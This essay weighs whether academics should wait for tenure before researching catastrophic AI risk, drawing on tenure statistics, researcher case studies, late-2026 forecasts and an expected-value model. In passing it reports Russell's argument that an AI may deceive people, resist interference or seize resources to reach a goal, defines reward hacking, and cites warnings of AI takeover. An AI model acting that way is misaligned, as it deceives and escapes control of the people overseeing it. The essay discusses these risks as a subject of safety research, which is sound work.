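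Huw Price became involved in AI risk before most of the recent progress in AI. He had held chairs in philosophy at Edinburgh and Sydney before moving to Cambridge, where he helped found CSER in 2012, at about 59. His co-founders were the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who had no academic career to protect. Price was not an AI researcher and had no particular reason to follow each new result, so the arguments probably mattered more to him than any demonstration did.

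Persuasion and evidence seem to have worked together in Bengio's case. He accepted the argument in Russell's book without acting on it, and ChatGPT later made it urgent. Without the book, he might have admired ChatGPT as a scientific success and thought no more about it.

### Tenured professors who disagree

Most tenured computer scientists have never worked on catastrophic AI risk. Some have no relevant expertise or prefer other problems. Others looked at the subject and thought its advocates were cranks. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Unsupported claims on LessWrong increased the suspicion, because established researchers concluded that people there were confident about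 things they didn't understand.

Yann LeCun is the most prominent professor to reject the danger. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knows the technology as well as they do, and is outspoken. The Decoder reports that he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think general AI will require fundamentally different designs from current systems. If so, we may learn little from today's chatbots about how dangerous later systems will be. Bengio gave up a similar argument in 2023. Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about the designs, that may be little reassurance that general AI is far off, since AI has become far more capable in the past three years and researchers are also working on new designs.

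LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as social animals, and engineers don't have to build that drive into a machine. They can give it safe objectives and improve the design over time, as they did with aircraft.

Russell answers that the machine needs no desire for power, because acquiring resources, preventing people from interfering, or deceiving them may help it achieve almost any fixed goal. He adds that the developers of language models don't choose the objectives directly, but train the models to imitate people and can't tell what goals the models absorb in the process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about engineering. LeCun expects designers to be able to specify and check what their systems are trying to do, while Russell thinks nobody yet knows how. Attributing LeCun's view to his long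 employment at Meta would be unfair, since Hinton's warnings came after ten years at Google.

Marcus is one of the best-known critics of claims that language models will lead to general AI, but he still signed the pause letter and wants governments to regulate the industry. Other professors think that AI is already doing harm through discrimination, disinformation and the growing power of large companies, and that talk of extinction distracts from this. When company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, some critics suspected them of seeking publicity or friendlier regulation.

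Professors may also agree about the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. Bengio describes a 1939 dispute between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10 percent and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A tenured professor who says nothing about AI risk may be following Fermi's rule, which is normal for scientists, rather than keeping quiet out of fear.

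Bengio thinks psychological biases affect both sides, including himself. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. Guessing at motives doesn't help much in deciding who is right. Professors who reject the danger may be protecting their self-image, as Bengio once did, but those who came to accept it may want to make up for past work or stay at the centre of events.

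### People who started without tenure

Most of the people who first took the danger of AI seriously did not have tenure, which suggests that it wasn't necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago without an academic post. Nick Bostrom popularized the example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips in a 2003 paper, two years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. When Stuart Russell became convinced of the danger in 2013, people outside mainstream AI had already been discussing it for years.

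Krueger is an especially useful comparison because he and Bengio worked in the same place. He began training in deep learning under Bengio and others at the University of Montreal in 2013, and took up AI risk well before Bengio went public. Bengio thanks him, among others, for help with the 2023 essay. Krueger had read much the same papers and had far less job security, so tenure can't explain the difference between them. Still an assistant professor, he has since founded a non-profit that calls for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on AI development, which is more than most tenured professors have asked for.

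The early starters may have been unusually brave, or unusually indifferent to an academic career. Others may have had the same worries and kept quiet, or left the field before anyone noticed them. The early starters are evidence that some people don't need tenure to begin, but we can't infer from them how many others would have joined if they'd had tenure.

### Why famous converts tell us little about ordinary professors

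Most well-known academics who warn about AI have tenure, and this would be true even if tenure had no effect on who speaks out, because it takes decades to become that famous. Suppose there are 1,000 tenured and 1,000 untenured professors of AI, and 3 percent of each group speak out. If a journalist profiles the four most famous of those 60, all four will almost certainly have tenure.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that tenure makes no difference. Suppose instead that 3 percent of tenured professors and 1 percent of untenured ones speak out. Tenure may then be tripling the share willing to do so, although 97 percent of those who have it still say nothing. The journalist would write the same four profiles, and their subjects might all truthfully say that tenure had nothing to do with their decision, because people at that level have so much other protection.

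An ordinary associate professor has no Turing Award, and their resignation wouldn't make the news. Tenure may be their only protection, and it could matter more to them than it did to Hinton. But they still depend on grant reviewers, have to attract students, and can't count on a donor to pay for a new institute. If they warned about AI risk, they might face all the embarrassment that Russell risked while having very little of his influence.

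The famous converts have probably made it easier for other professors to take up AI risk. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. A professor who takes it up in 2026 may be following a fashion, and needs much less courage than Russell did in 2013. Recent conversions are even harder to interpret because the subject became more respectable at about the same time as the evidence grew stronger.

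Studying people who aren't famous would be more informative. More than 100 professors of AI, most of them unknown to the public, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A researcher could list everyone in the same departments, note who had signed, and compare assistant professors in their last two years before the tenure decision with associate professors in their first two years after it. The two groups would be similar in age and reputation, and both would have seen the same advances in AI. If the newly tenured signed much more often, that would be reasonable evidence that tenure helps, though the comparison would miss anyone who had already lost a job. It would also cover only a one-sentence statement that the heads of the leading AI companies also signed. Signatures can't show whether tenure makes people more willing to spend ten years on the subject, which is a much larger commitment.

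## What work on AI risk costs an untenured researcher now

AI risk research on current systems no longer seems to damage a junior career, though theory and campaigning may still do so. The advice to leave AI risk until after tenure assumes that the subject is damaging, which was plausible when most computer scientists thought it was silly.

### From fringe to fashionable

In the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, opened *Facing ai extinction* (2023) with the exchange and asked why so many AI researchers dismissed the danger too.

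Two and a half years later, in late 2025, Krueger described that attitude in the past tense in his "very fringe" remark to Transformer. Saphra's remark that AI safety is a "super, super hot topic" also dates from late 2025. Both are impressions, but growth in the number of people trying to enter the field supports them. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

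Saphra said that academia was "not hurting for students", which is an advantage for an assistant professor, who needs good students to produce research. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. A junior professor might now choose a safety topic to help their career.

Students don't vote on tenure, however. One participant in the online discussion about PhDs thought junior and senior computer scientists study different things mainly because different subjects were popular when they were in graduate school. If so, a tenure committee in 2026 may include several people who learned early on to see AI risk as a subject for cranks. Letters from outside experts have probably become easier to get. Ten years ago, few tenured professors could have written an informed letter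 about a candidate's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and many more can now.

Popularity has also brought new complaints from some language researchers, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. An assistant professor can avoid most of this criticism by publishing at those conferences and citing the older work, but a reviewer who is tired of the trend may not notice that they have done so.

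### Four researchers who didn't wait

Jacob Steinhardt comes closest to the example the MIT student asked for, a recently appointed professor who pursued an unpopular agenda and still got tenure. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls the field's foundational research roadmap. Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021) introduced him as an assistant professor working on alignment and on reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. He gave his reasons openly before his promotion, in a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* that predicted AI would potentially automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades.

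The research foundation Schmidt Sciences gave Steinhardt an early-career fellowship in 2023, and its *Jacob Steinhardt* lists alignment as the problem he was funded to work on. He was an associate professor by April 2025, according to SCAI's speaker biography for a Singapore conference on AI, *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). That rank normally carries tenure at Berkeley.

But much of his work was useful to people with no interest in AI risk. He helped design MMLU, a test of language models on subjects from mathematics to law, which LawZero calls the most common benchmark of AI capabilities. A committee could have ignored everything he had written about the future and still had a strong case for promoting him. Alignment research was also much less unpopular by 2025 than when he started.

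Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021, and the EECS department promoted him to associate professor without tenure, an intermediate rank, from July 2025. The department's announcement, *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*, describes his research as "the problem of agent alignment" and mentions his seminar on the subject. It also credits him with outreach to policymakers, opinion pieces and international discussions of AI safety, though it doesn't mention extinction. Departments don't usually advertise work that embarrasses them, so this is decent evidence that MIT doesn't object to his.

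His tenure decision is probably some time away. Jacob Andreas, who works on language models in the same department, arrived in 2019, reached the intermediate rank in 2023 and received tenure in July 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*. If Hadfield-Menell also waits three years between the two promotions, he will get his decision in 2028.

Krueger has been much blunter about extinction, and he is still an assistant professor. CIFAR's *David Krueger* and *David Scott Krueger*, from Mila, the Montreal AI institute where he is based, both describe his work as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, including through advocacy. Either organisation could easily have written "robust machine learning" instead. CIFAR awarded him one of its AI chairs in 2025. His rank isn't good evidence that he has been penalised for this work, because he has changed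 universities and countries since 2021 and spent time as a research director at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Stephen Casper finished a doctorate at MIT in 2026 and has just been hired for a new tenure-track post in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He told Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, that he supports a pause in AI development and puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10 percent. He said this makes him either "a total doomer" or one of the least worried people present, depending on the room. He would also like less research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, an opinion more likely to annoy people inside the AI safety community than outside it. He had 61 papers and about 5,000 citations when Harvard hired him, and his opinions evidently didn't outweigh that strong record.

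None of the four seems to have said publicly that he lost a grant, a job or a promotion because of his work on AI risk. But three of them still need their colleagues' votes and would be unwise to complain about those colleagues in public.

The bigger problem is that anyone looking for examples will find people who are doing well. Suppose 50 assistant professors work openly on AI risk, and this cuts their chance of tenure from 80 to 60 percent. Thirty will still get it, and they will have websites, students and press coverage. The ten who would have gotten tenure with a safer subject will be much harder to find.

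### How often assistant professors get tenure

Published tenure rates range from about 60 percent to 96 percent, mostly because some are based on everyone hired and others only on people who came up for tenure.

The best recent figures on how many new hires get tenure come from the University of Michigan. The ADVANCE Program's *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (2026) followed every assistant professor who started between 2003 and 2012 and counted those who had tenure within ten years. It found that the share was much higher for those hired in the second five years than in the first. Those who got tenure had spent an average of 6.06 years as assistant professors. At Brown, by contrast, The Brown Daily Herald's *Cohort tenure rate drops 20 percent* (2014) reported a fall: 81 percent of the 1999–2000 hires got tenure, but only 61 percent of the people who joined six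 years later did.

In *Survival Analysis of Faculty Retention in Science and Engineering by Gender*, Kaminski and Geisler (2012) used old university catalogues to track 2,966 assistant professors at 14 American universities. They found that 64 percent became associate professors where they started, and that half of all those hired had left within 10.9 years. Mathematicians left significantly sooner than the rest.

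People who come up for tenure do better. In a 2010 report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, 86 percent of 631 tenure decisions about men were favorable. At the most prestigious institutions the figure was 78 percent. Harvard Magazine's *Committee Recommends a More Transparent Tenure Process* (2021) gives 70 percent for Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* (2023) quotes a Columbia astronomer who puts that university's rate at 96 percent.

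| Group | Share who got tenure |
|---|---|
| **Everyone hired** | |
| Michigan, hired 2003–07 | 59% |
| Michigan, hired 2008–12 | 73% |
| Brown, hired 2005–06 | 61% |
| Science and engineering, 14 universities | 64% (promoted to associate professor) |
| **Only people who stood for tenure** | |
| Harvard arts and sciences, 2009–2020 | 70% |
| Men, departments surveyed by the National Academies | 86% |
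| Columbia | 96% |

People who leave before their tenure review account for much of the gap. Michigan can't tell which of its departing assistant professors it had denied tenure, so any breakdown is a guess. If 90 percent of those reviewed for tenure got it, then the 73 percent success rate among everyone hired means that 81 percent were reviewed, including 8 percent who were denied, and 19 percent left beforehand. Some of those 19 percent would have left for better jobs, and others because someone had warned them that they would be denied.

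There seems to be no reliable figure for how often computer science departments deny tenure. The Computing Research Association surveys North American computing departments every year, but according to its *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, it doesn't ask for departures by rank. Its list of reasons for leaving also has no category for being denied tenure. Someone who was denied tenure and found another university job would be counted under "Took Academic Position Elsewhere".

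A participant in the online discussion about PhDs estimated that 65 to 90 percent of candidates get tenure, depending on the university, and guessed about 80 percent for leading computer science departments. That guess is plausible, but it is one person's impression.

A department's size and growth also affect the chance of tenure. Michael Witherell, a physicist whom Princeton refused tenure in 1981, told Physics Today that the chance approaches 100 percent when a department has seven tenured professors for each one on the tenure track. That ratio makes sense for a department of constant size, where people spend about six years on probation and perhaps forty with tenure. The 89 computing departments that CRA followed from 2020 to 2025 had only about two associate or full professors for each assistant professor. That would be alarming in a stable field, but computing departments had been growing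 quickly. If the growth stops, they may have to become more selective. In 2025, for the first time in those years, the number of professors fell at every rank.

### Why refusals are hard to find

There appears to be no documented case of a university denying someone tenure because of work on AI risk. This is limited reassurance, because universities keep the process secret and don't explain their refusals. Even public universities black out parts of the file. The cosmologist Sean Carroll had heard only encouragement before the University of Chicago denied him tenure in 2006. He suspects that writing a textbook counted against him, but told Physics Today, "I don't really know why I was denied tenure."

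Many assistant professors who fail to earn tenure are also never formally refused it. Over ten years, the physics department at Pennsylvania State University granted tenure to nine people and refused nobody, but it "gently" urged two assistant professors to move on. Leaving early spares them the stigma of a refusal and gives them a better chance of a tenure-track job elsewhere. Records would show only that an AI risk researcher who left this way had changed jobs, and the researcher might prefer not to reveal the reason.

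Tenure denials become public mainly when someone contests them. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Discuss Tenure Denials* reports that Harvard denied tenure to Durba Mitra, who studies women and gender, at a late stage that typically involves the president and provost, which surprised many of Mitra's colleagues. An assistant professor whose department supports AI safety research therefore still has to satisfy people from other fields, who may know the subject only from the news.

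Another reason is that many of the people who started assistant professorships during the recent boom in AI safety haven't reached a tenure decision yet. Someone hired in 2023 would normally come up for tenure in 2028 or 2029.

Even with complete records, it would be hard to show that someone was denied tenure for working on AI risk. Meg Urry, an astronomer at Yale, told Physics Today that 5 to 10 percent of candidates are so good that they have to get tenure, a similar share haven't done enough, and the vast majority could go either way. A committee that disliked AI risk research could turn down someone in that middle group for having too few grants, and might sincerely believe that was the reason.

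The nearest parallel may be research on how to teach physics. Iowa State University hired David Meltzer to set up a group in that field, then refused him tenure in 2004. He thinks this was partly because the physics department had second thoughts about the subject. Ingrid Novodvorsky joined the University of Arizona, where the department chair wanted to expand the same field, but she found that few colleagues agreed and left the tenure track without applying for tenure. A department that hires an AI safety specialist in 2026 because students want one could also change its mind by 2032.

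Posts that depend on outside money carry a related risk. Physics Today reports that a department may accept several years of free teaching from someone with external support, then drop that person when it would have to start paying. Donors fund a lot of AI safety research, so a candidate in such a post should ask early who will pay the salary after tenure.

### Which kinds of work cost the most

Experiments on current AI models probably don't hurt an assistant professor's reputation, and may help it. The results come quickly, leading conferences publish them, and companies can use them. Saphra, who researches interpretability, is set to become a professor at Boston University. The main difficulty now is competing with companies. Krueger told Transformer that some academics feel their work is less relevant without access to the newest models. An assistant professor may also spend months on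 a problem that a company solves first, but the same is true of research on making models more capable.

An untenured theorist working on AI risk has little to fear if they can prove a publishable result every year or two, but takes a greater risk if they expect a single large result after ten years. Mathematical work on AI risk can do well at ordinary conferences once it is finished. In 2022, for example, Krueger and several colleagues published a paper on reward hacking at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They called a training score "unhackable" if a system can never raise it by behaving in a way that its designers like less, and proved that almost no useful score is unhackable when the system is free to behave in any way at all.

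Choosing a safer topic still carries risk. Physics Today reports that departments commonly advise assistant professors to keep their research mainstream, but Urry says those professors "can be dinged for not having done something paradigm changing".

Arguing that AI could cause extinction seems to do little harm to the career of someone who also has a good research record. Steinhardt, Krueger and Casper all kept publishing technical papers while saying what they thought about the future. Someone who wrote essays about extinction instead of papers would have trouble in a computer science department, mainly because the tenure committee wouldn't count the essays as research. Researchers can also raise the same worry in work that committees recognise. *Harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems*, which Krueger co-authored, appeared in 2023 at a leading conference on the ethics of computing.

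Public campaigning is probably the most dangerous work for an untenured researcher, and Krueger's work with his non-profit, Evitable, is the best test case. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Mattila reports that Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" and that ending production of advanced AI chips might be the most robust way to stop the race. Since leaving the British institute he helped establish, Krueger has called many of its methods "silly" and "BS". In *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that the AI industry's plan for a slowdown didn't go far enough.

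A campaign like this could hurt an assistant professor by taking time that the committee may think belongs to research. If Carroll is right that a textbook counted against him, a non-profit could easily do the same. Krueger could also lose letters of support, because the people he criticises include some who might otherwise write them. But Montreal is Bengio's university, and it would be odd for it to punish a colleague for taking the danger seriously. A junior professor who said the same things in a department without someone like Bengio would be taking a bigger risk.

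Advising policymakers seems much safer than campaigning, since MIT listed such advice among Hadfield-Menell's contributions. At a policy school, it is part of the job. Casper's argument for taxing and regulating AI companies would be a sideline in a computer science department, but at the Kennedy School it is close to what Harvard hired him to study.

### Philosophy and the social sciences

Philosophers have an easier time publishing arguments about extinction, because producing arguments is their job. David Thorstad, an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, has made existential risk a main subject of his research and writes a blog about it. In episode 18 of the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, he discussed ways people overestimate such risks. So an untenured philosopher can evidently work on the subject in public, at least as a sceptic. A philosopher who believes the risks are serious may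 not be received as well, since colleagues who think AI risk is exaggerated will prefer a sceptic.

However, philosophers and social scientists have more to lose than computer scientists if they don't get tenure. A computer scientist can try another university, a company or a safety non-profit. Computing departments filled only 78 percent of their searches for assistant professors in 2025, and CRA found that rejected offers were the most common reason for unfilled posts. AI companies have hired a few philosophers, including Levinstein, who moved to Anthropic, but there are far fewer such jobs, and none would suit a philosopher who wants to criticise the companies.

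The expected loss of research time can differ greatly between fields even if working on AI risk raises the chance of being refused tenure equally in both. Suppose the increase is 10 percentage points. A computer scientist who would need a year to find an equally good research job loses an expected 0.1 years of research. A philosopher with 30 years left in their career, and only an even chance of finding another research post, loses about 1.5 years.

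Daniel Gilbert, the Harvard psychologist who advises untenured professors not to write for the public, has also studied how people feel after a tenure decision. He told Physics Today that those who are denied tenure are as happy five years later as those who get it. That should make the risk of denial less frightening, but a philosopher who is denied tenure and becomes a secondary school teacher may have little time for research on AI risk, even if they are happy in the job.

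## Whether there is time to wait for tenure

An assistant professor who started in autumn 2026 will normally get a tenure decision in 2032, and a doctoral student who started then will normally get one in about 2038. Some forecasters think AI will probably overtake human researchers in 2027, while others don't expect anything comparable until the middle of the century. An academic who waits for tenure may therefore get it well before that happens or several years too late.

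### What experts expected in late 2026

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training language models from human feedback. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals, with a president no more able to stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked for numbers, Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

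The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at least as worried. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They revised their forecast in under three months, mostly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 percent.

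Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have read too much into that report. The report concerns the automation of AI research, and an AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other work. Anthropic may also have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also doubts the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, the company ought to prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues.

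Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between these two and gives slightly less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Some forecasts give much longer timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord, the former FHI philosopher, gives a median of 2038, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 from a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The panel was forecasting when AI would beat top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the cost.

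The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the METR report, and its members may also have been too conservative. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to shorten the longest forecasts somewhat, though a good record over 18 months doesn't prove that anyone can predict 20 years ahead.

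The last column of the table converts each forecast into the constant yearly chance that would produce the same odds.

| Forecast | Event | Odds | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 32–60% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | About 33% within a year | 33% |
| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2033 | 9% |
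| Ord, March 2026 | AI powerful enough to take over if its goals were wrong | 50% by 2038 | 6% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks | 50% by 2050 | 3% |

The events differ, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. What matters to someone waiting for tenure is when a professor's research or warnings stop making a difference, and none of the events marks that moment exactly. It could come before AI can do every job, if companies have already made the important decisions, or it could come later. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats the arrival of superintelligence and a rapid transformation of the world as separate claims, and points out that electricity took decades to change how people live.

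### A model of the choice

The earlier calculation, in which waiting had to raise the chance of tenure by 20 percentage points, assumed there would always be time to do the work afterwards. A slightly bigger model can drop that assumption.

The model covers 20 years, with the tenure decision after year 6. It assumes that research on AI risk is worth 1 unit a year before tenure and 5 units a year with it, because a tenured professor has more students, credibility and freedom. Someone who is denied tenure stops doing the research. An assistant professor who waits until after tenure to start it has an 85 percent chance of tenure, and one who starts now has a 55 percent chance. Each year there is a probability *h* that further work becomes worthless, either because of a catastrophe or because AI has solved the problem.

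The chance that the window is still open in year *t* is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Call the sum of these chances *S*₁ for years 1 to 6 and *S*₂ for years 7 to 20. The expected value of each plan is then

start now = *S*₁ + 0.55 × 5 × *S*₂

wait = 0.85 × 5 × *S*₂

Waiting is better if 0.30 × 5 × *S*₂ is greater than *S*₁, meaning that the extra chance of tenured work is worth more than the six years of early work.

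| Yearly chance of closing | Chance the window is open after 6 years | Gain from waiting | Early work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 21 | 6 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.5 | 2.95 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The two plans break even when *h* is close to 13 percent, which gives the window an even chance of closing within five years. If Christiano or the AI Futures Project is right about the pace, the assistant professor should start now. If Ord's median or the panel's is right, waiting is clearly better. A doctoral student has a harder choice, because the tenure decision is twelve years away. Even on Ord's median, the window has only about a 50 percent chance of still being open by then.

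Ord's main advice is to plan for the whole range of forecasts rather than pick one, and this favours waiting. If *h* is equally likely to be 3 percent or 30 percent, its average is 16.5 percent, which is above the break-even point. Yet waiting is still better, with an average gain of 7.2 against a loss of 3.7. If AI comes slowly, a tenured professor has many productive years, and these outweigh the small amount that an early starter could do if AI comes fast. But this calculation assumes that a year of work is equally valuable in both cases, which many people dispute.

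### Which inputs are guesses

The six-year probation is realistic, but most of the other inputs are guesses. The 85 percent figure is close to published success rates for people who stand for tenure, but well above the rates for everyone hired. Without drift, only the gap between the two chances of tenure matters, and nobody has measured how much AI risk research reduces that chance. The values of 5 for tenured work and 0 for work after a refusal are also invented. The table shows how far the break-even point moves when one input changes.

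| Change to the model | Waiting is better if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Starting now costs 40 points of the chance of tenure | 16% |
| It costs 20 points | 9% |
| It costs 10 points | 1.5% |
| A year with tenure is worth 2 units | 3% |
| People refused tenure carry on at half the value of tenured work | 6% |

If the penalty for starting now is less than about 8.6 points, waiting is the worse choice even when there is no deadline. The penalty may well be that small for experiments on current AI models. A 30-point penalty is more plausible for public campaigning or slow theory.

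The model's assumption that people denied tenure stop working on AI risk fits philosophers better than computer scientists, who have more job options elsewhere. The model therefore makes waiting for tenure look better for computer scientists than it is.

### Drift

Some people who wait for tenure won't take up the work once they have it, though the discussion so far has assumed that everyone does so immediately. After six years they may have students and grants in another subject, or they may have come to share their colleagues' opinion of AI risk. This change of interests or values during the wait is called drift.

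If only 70 percent of those who wait ever take up the work, their chance of ending up as a tenured AI risk researcher falls from 85 to about 60 percent, barely above the 55 percent for those who start now. Waiting is then worse even with no deadline, because it gains 3.2 units and loses 6 units of early work. If 90 percent take up the work, waiting is better when *h* is below about 9 percent. If 80 percent do, *h* must be below about 4 percent.

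The 70 percent is a guess too. About two-thirds of the professors Tripodi and colleagues studied started a new topic after tenure, but nobody knows how many had planned to. People who deliberately postpone a subject they care about may be more likely than average to take it up later. But success at conventional research can make people slower to change, as it did when deep learning arrived.

Early starters can also lose interest. If one in ten dropped the subject on getting tenure and there were no deadline, waiting with 70 percent follow-through would again be slightly ahead, by 41.7 units to 40.7. An early starter who loses interest at that point has still done six years of work on the subject, compared with none for someone who loses interest while waiting.

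### Splitting the time

An assistant professor could also spend a third of the six years on AI risk and the rest on conventional research, much as Tegmark did with his speculative papers. If each hour on AI risk reduced the chance of tenure by the same amount, splitting the time would never be the best plan, because if the first hour were worthwhile, every other hour would be too.

The penalty probably isn't proportional to the time spent, though. A committee may overlook a side interest in someone with a strong conventional record and object only when it becomes most of their work. If spending a third of the time on it lowers the chance of tenure by just 5 points, to 80 percent, the totals are as follows.

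| Yearly chance of closing | Wait | Split the time | Start full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.5 | 58.0 | 44.5 |
| 10% | 15.7 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Splitting is the best of the three when *h* is between about 6 and 15 percent, and is never far behind outside that range. It should also reduce drift, since a professor with a few papers and a student in the subject has less to restart after tenure. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback when things take longer. A split comes closest to avoiding both problems, although the 5-point penalty that makes it attractive is also a guess.

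### How much less later work is worth

Even if there is still time to reduce AI risk after tenure, work done then may be worth less than work done now. The MIT student who argued against the tenure track would give up about two hours of work 15 years from now for one hour today. That is equivalent to discounting later work by 4.5 percent a year, and waiting for tenure would still make sense at that rate.

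In another online discussion, one participant proposed dividing the value of work by ten for every decade of delay, which is a decline of about 21 percent a year. A second suggested dividing by three to five, or about 10 to 15 percent a year, but didn't think ten was crazy. In the model, waiting breaks even at a factor of about four per decade, so the two participants disagree by enough to change whether waiting is worthwhile.

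The participant who proposed ten was thinking about crowding. If the field keeps growing at its current rate, it might put almost a thousand times as much total effort into the problem over 20 years as over five. We don't know how hard the problem is, but if every order of magnitude of difficulty from easy to extremely hard is equally likely, each doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. An extra researcher therefore matters less in a larger field, adding a tenth to the effort when there are ten others but only a ten-thousandth when there are 10,000. The participant put the penalty from crowding at about twentyfold per decade, then halved it to about tenfold because the problem should be easier to work on later.

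Discounts for crowding add to the chance that the window closes. Ord's median implies a 6 percent chance per year that it closes, and a crowding discount of a factor of three per decade raises the combined rate to about 15 percent, so waiting is the worse choice. The student's two-to-one rate would raise the combined rate to only about 10 percent, and the student's rate may already include the chance of being too late.

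Cotton-Barratt (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starting from uncertainty about when AI will arrive. Early work can help whenever AI arrives, but work planned for later can't help if AI arrives first. He argues that we may be neglecting the case where AI comes soon, even if it is relatively unlikely, because we would have no time to make up for that neglect.

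Krueger thought the opposite, that effort matters more if AI comes later. *AI x-risk reduction* was pessimistic about short timelines, and he later added that they might also be the less neglected case because so many people were concentrating on them. If he is right, an academic should give little weight to the fast case, where nothing they do will help much, and the slow case favours waiting for tenure.

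Ord also defends slow work, though not waiting for tenure in particular. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a newsletter edition of his essay, gives the example of a book that takes five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in those five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. His other examples are doctorates, foundational research and training students. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI. Ten years earlier, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, and didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

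But an academic who founds a field works on it from the first year, so Ord's examples support starting a slow project more than postponing it. Six years of unrelated papers don't compound in the same way. They can build a reputation that helps later, but the model already includes that benefit by valuing tenured work at five times as much.

One reader in the forum discussion of *broad timelines* replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines because they are riskier and easier to plan for. The reader added that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes sooner. The reader gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, which is almost exactly the model's break-even point.

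In the earlier example, where *h* is equally likely to be 3 or 30 percent, starting now becomes the better plan if a year of work in the fast case is worth more than about five times as much as a year in the slow case. A ratio like that is plausible on the reader's argument but much too high on Krueger's. Nobody seems to have good evidence about which is right.

### What slow research is worth if AI can do it

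Even if humanity survives the arrival of very capable AI, ten years of a theorist's work may lose most of its value, because an AI could do the same work in months. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. A professor who receives tenure after such an AI exists may be free to pursue a long project but have little reason to do the research personally.

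If a theorist is five years into a project that needs ten years of human work when an AI arrives that works ten times as fast, the AI can finish the rest in six months. It would have taken a year to do the whole project, so the theorist's five years brought the result forward by only six months. If the AI were a hundred times as fast as a human, those five years would have brought the result forward by about 18 days.

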